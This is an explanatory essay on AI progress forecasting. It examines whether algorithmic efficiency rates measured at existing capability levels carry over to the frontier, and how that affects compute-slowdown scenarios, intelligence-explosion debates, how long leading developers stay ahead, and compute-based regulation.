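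METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures model from 33 parameters to eight. The simpler model starts with efficiency improving 5x a year and compute growing 2.6x, so effective compute initially grows 13x a year. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, calls such inputs basically educated guesses and lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties.

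A single multiplier is correct for scale-independent improvements, and it can be reasonable in other cases if the forecaster chooses a rate that reflects progress at the frontier. It is a mistake to use a catch-up rate as if it were a frontier rate.

### How much the rate matters

Suppose training compute grows 5x a year. If efficiency improves 3x a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute grows 15x a year. With Scher's median catch-up rate of 16x, it grows 80x.

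The next table shows what happens if only part of the 16x saving applies at the frontier. The shares are logarithmic, so half of a 16x saving is 4x.

| Share of the 16x saving that applies at the frontier | Yearly efficiency gain there | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16x | 80x | 1.6 years |
| Half | 4x | 20x | 2.3 years |
| A quarter | 2x | 10x | 3.0 years |
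| None | 1x | 5x | 4.3 years |

Nobody has measured this share directly. A 3x rate would correspond to a share of about 40%, but we can't determine the share from Ho and colleagues' figure because they assumed a single rate for all levels.

A forecaster can misjudge how much of recent progress came from efficiency and still match recent trends. The AI Futures Project sets its scale so that the current growth in effective compute corresponds to the current rise in ECI, which is 15 points a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute is therefore worth 7.9 points if effective compute grows 80x a year, and 12.8 points if it grows 15x. In both cases, ECI would rise another 15 points next year if current growth continues. But if compute stops growing and efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, ECI would rise 9.5 points a year in the 80x case and 6.1 in the 15x case.

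Fitting past data well is weak evidence that a forecast can predict what happens if compute growth slows. A better test is to compare models of different sizes trained with the same methods, which shows how much capability extra compute adds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made this comparison, but with only 12 suitable models.

### When compute stops growing

If training runs stopped getting larger, scale-independent improvements would keep helping and new ones would add to the gain, but gains that come from enlarging runs would stop. For example, Gundlach and colleagues' mixture-of-experts series improved by 63% a year relative to the LSTM only because the runs kept growing.

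Suppose efficiency relative to an old method has been improving 3.2x a year, with 2x from new scale-independent methods and 1.6x from larger runs. A forecaster who expects the 3.2x to continue through five years of constant compute would predict a gain of about 340x. If researchers kept making discoveries at the same pace, the actual gain would be 32x, because runs would no longer be getting larger.

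Distillation could still make existing capabilities cheaper, but only until other developers' models caught up with the best available teacher model. Catch-up progress could therefore remain strong for some time after frontier progress had slowed.

New methods might also arrive more slowly, because researchers need compute to test them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this with an equation from economics:

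dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the efficiency multiplier and E is the compute used for experiments. A higher β means that new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. If E grows steadily, the logarithmic growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E.

One cited estimate of λ/β at OpenAI is about 0.95. At that value, if all compute grows 5x a year, efficiency improves 4.6x a year and effective compute grows 23x. If compute growth falls to 2x, efficiency growth eventually falls to 1.9x, and effective compute grows only 3.9x a year. A forecaster who treated the 4.6x as fixed would predict that effective compute grows 9.2x a year.

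If experiment compute stops growing altogether, the equation gives

A(t) = (1 + β · g · t)^(1/β)

where g is the initial logarithmic growth rate and A starts at 1. Efficiency keeps improving, but ever more slowly. METR's model uses values of β between 0.3 and 1. Starting from 3x a year, the total gain after five years would be 26x with β at 0.3 and 6.5x with β at 1. A constant 3x rate would give 243x.

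### Delays to longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to METR's time horizon, a measure of task length. They used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, the slowdown delays the arrival of AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

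These dates are probably too late. They extend a trend in which time horizons doubled about every seven months, but the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Faster progress would also shorten the delays, since systems would pass more of the milestones before compute growth slowed. But the faster trend may not last either. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suspects the speedup came from companies scaling up reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute.

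The main result is that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. If the model includes human researchers, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. But the historical data can't really test the claim, because compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and anything else that improved steadily over those years could explain the trend equally well.

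Whitfill and colleagues' other test is more relevant to upward transfer. They compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and estimated most of the models' time horizons from benchmark scores. After they adjusted for how developers had divided compute between model size and data, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within each family and benchmark. Extra compute therefore helped both families by a similar proportion, as one would expect if the effect of the difference in their methods didn't depend on scale.

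Two model families are too few to establish this for AI in general, and the lines flattened slightly for the largest models. Allowing for that flattening increased the delay in reaching one-week tasks from two years to seven. A small change in the returns to compute at high capability levels can therefore affect a forecast more than the choice between two plausible efficiency rates.

### Can automated research make up for it?

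In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better or more numerous researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that compute, not labour, limits research, so their forecast is not evidence against it.

Much of the debate concerns a number called the returns to software research, r. If researchers double the total effort that has ever gone into AI software, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research and its output is proportional to software efficiency, so research goes twice as fast when efficiency doubles. If r is above 1, the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, so it comes sooner than the last one. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

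Davidson and Houlden simulate this process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. According to the AI Futures Project, they rely mainly on how quickly the compute needed for the same performance has fallen, then raise their estimates to account for capability gains at the same compute. Upward transfer therefore affects this debate too, because a fast fall in compute requirements at existing capability levels can make r look high.

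Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's newsletter that many estimates of r use a rate of 3x a year, which he considers too low. Using his best guess of 10x would raise those estimates several-fold. But he also thinks the estimates attribute too much of the progress to research, because much of the measured gain came from using a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger training runs. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would not get the gains from larger runs. If part of the 10x rate applies only to catching up to existing capabilities, using the full rate would also overstate r.

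The reply is that automated researchers might discover methods that work much better at the same compute, find many smaller scale-independent improvements, or build better training data and practice environments. Ho accepts all of this in principle but asks why, if it is easy, people haven't already done it. He now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely, but still gives a 15% chance to about five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

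His question is reasonable, but AI companies have never been able to try with millions of automated researchers. Capabilities also improved recently without much growth in training compute, which suggests that the limit isn't absolute. But that progress used more compute for reinforcement learning and for generating answers, so it doesn't show what would happen if all compute stayed fixed.

### Would better data run out?

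Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether automated researchers could keep improving training data. So far, developers have mostly filtered human writing, paid experts for demonstrations or built exercises from human-made software. These methods bring data closer to the quality of the best human work. To exceed that quality, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, which is harder.

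AI systems are trained on a huge number of articles, tutorials and programs about the Transformer. If they invented a replacement, no such collection would exist for it, and they might understand it less well than the Transformer. They could write new training material about it, but that would take time and compute.

Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time an intelligence explosion takes. Reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality, and data in many fields has been approaching the human level without an obvious slowdown. Forethought's main argument is that the difficulty would be about the same at every later stage, so even if every step took 50% longer, each could still be shorter than the one before.

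Forethought is more worried about scale-dependent methods. If progress would have been half as fast without growth in training compute, r should be halved, and this could "very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion. The table shows the difference, assuming that r starts at 1.2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
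| r = 1.2 | 6.0 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months |
| r = 1.2, with every step 50% longer | 9.0 months | 8.0 months | 7.1 months |
| r = 0.6 | 16 months | 26 months | 41 months |

The data argument depends on the delay staying the same. In the second row, a delay that grew by more than about 12% with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. Forethought gives plausible reasons to expect a constant delay, but it has no measurements above human level. Assuming a constant delay there is similar to assuming a constant compute-equivalent gain in a range that nobody has tested.

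New software also takes time to put to use. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now include time for the training run that developers need before an improvement can make their best model more capable. This lowers the forecasts' probability of a very fast takeoff.

### How long can the largest developers stay ahead?

Catch-up rates, including savings from distillation, are much better suited to predicting how long a capability stays limited to the largest developers.

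Suppose the first model with some ability takes 10^27 FLOP to train, and a smaller developer can use only 10^25. If the compute needed falls 16x a year, the smaller developer can train such a model after about 20 months. At 3x a year, it has to wait more than four years. If the compute it can use also doubles every year, the wait falls to 16 months at the faster rate and 2.6 years at the slower one.

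The AI Futures Project cites a gap of about seven months between the best American and Chinese models on the ECI. Over seven months, efficiency gains of 16x per year would cut the compute needed to reach a fixed capability level to about a fifth, while gains of 3x per year would cut it roughly in half. A follower could therefore stay seven months behind the leader with considerably less compute, particularly if it can learn from the leader's outputs.

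Efficiency trends also affect rules based on training compute. Suppose a government regulates models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP because they have a certain capability. If the compute needed for that capability falls 16x a year, developers could reach it with 4 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. At 3x a year, they would need about 10^25. Slower efficiency gains at the frontier would not stop developers from reaching that capability with less compute than the threshold.

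If compute growth slowed, smaller developers might get closer to the leaders, because they could keep copying while the frontier advanced more slowly. A software intelligence explosion could widen the gap. Even if followers stayed seven months behind, the leaders could gain far more capability in those seven months than they do now.

### What to check before using a rate

A forecaster who wants to carry an efficiency rate from one capability level to another should check several things:

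- Whether the study held capability fixed or measured how much capability rises at a fixed amount of compute, preferably close to that of the largest runs.
- Whether the gain is relative to methods that developers still use.
- How much of the saving came from copying a stronger model.
- What the compute figure leaves out, such as reinforcement learning, failed experiments and long answers.
- How far the forecast goes beyond the largest run in which researchers tested the saving, and whether a small change in slope would reverse the conclusion.
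- Whether the efficiency rate would stay the same if compute growth changed. It is safer to vary the two together than to treat them as independent.

The forecaster should then predict how much compute the first model to reach a specified new level will need, before anyone trains it. Suppose current methods would take 10^27 FLOP to reach that level. If the full 16x saving applies, a developer should need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. If half of it applies on a log scale, a 4x saving, the developer should need 2.5 × 10^26, and if none does, still 10^27. One result would be a noisy test, since the first developer might use more compute than necessary, but comparing a series of such predictions with results would begin to show how much of the saving applies at new levels.
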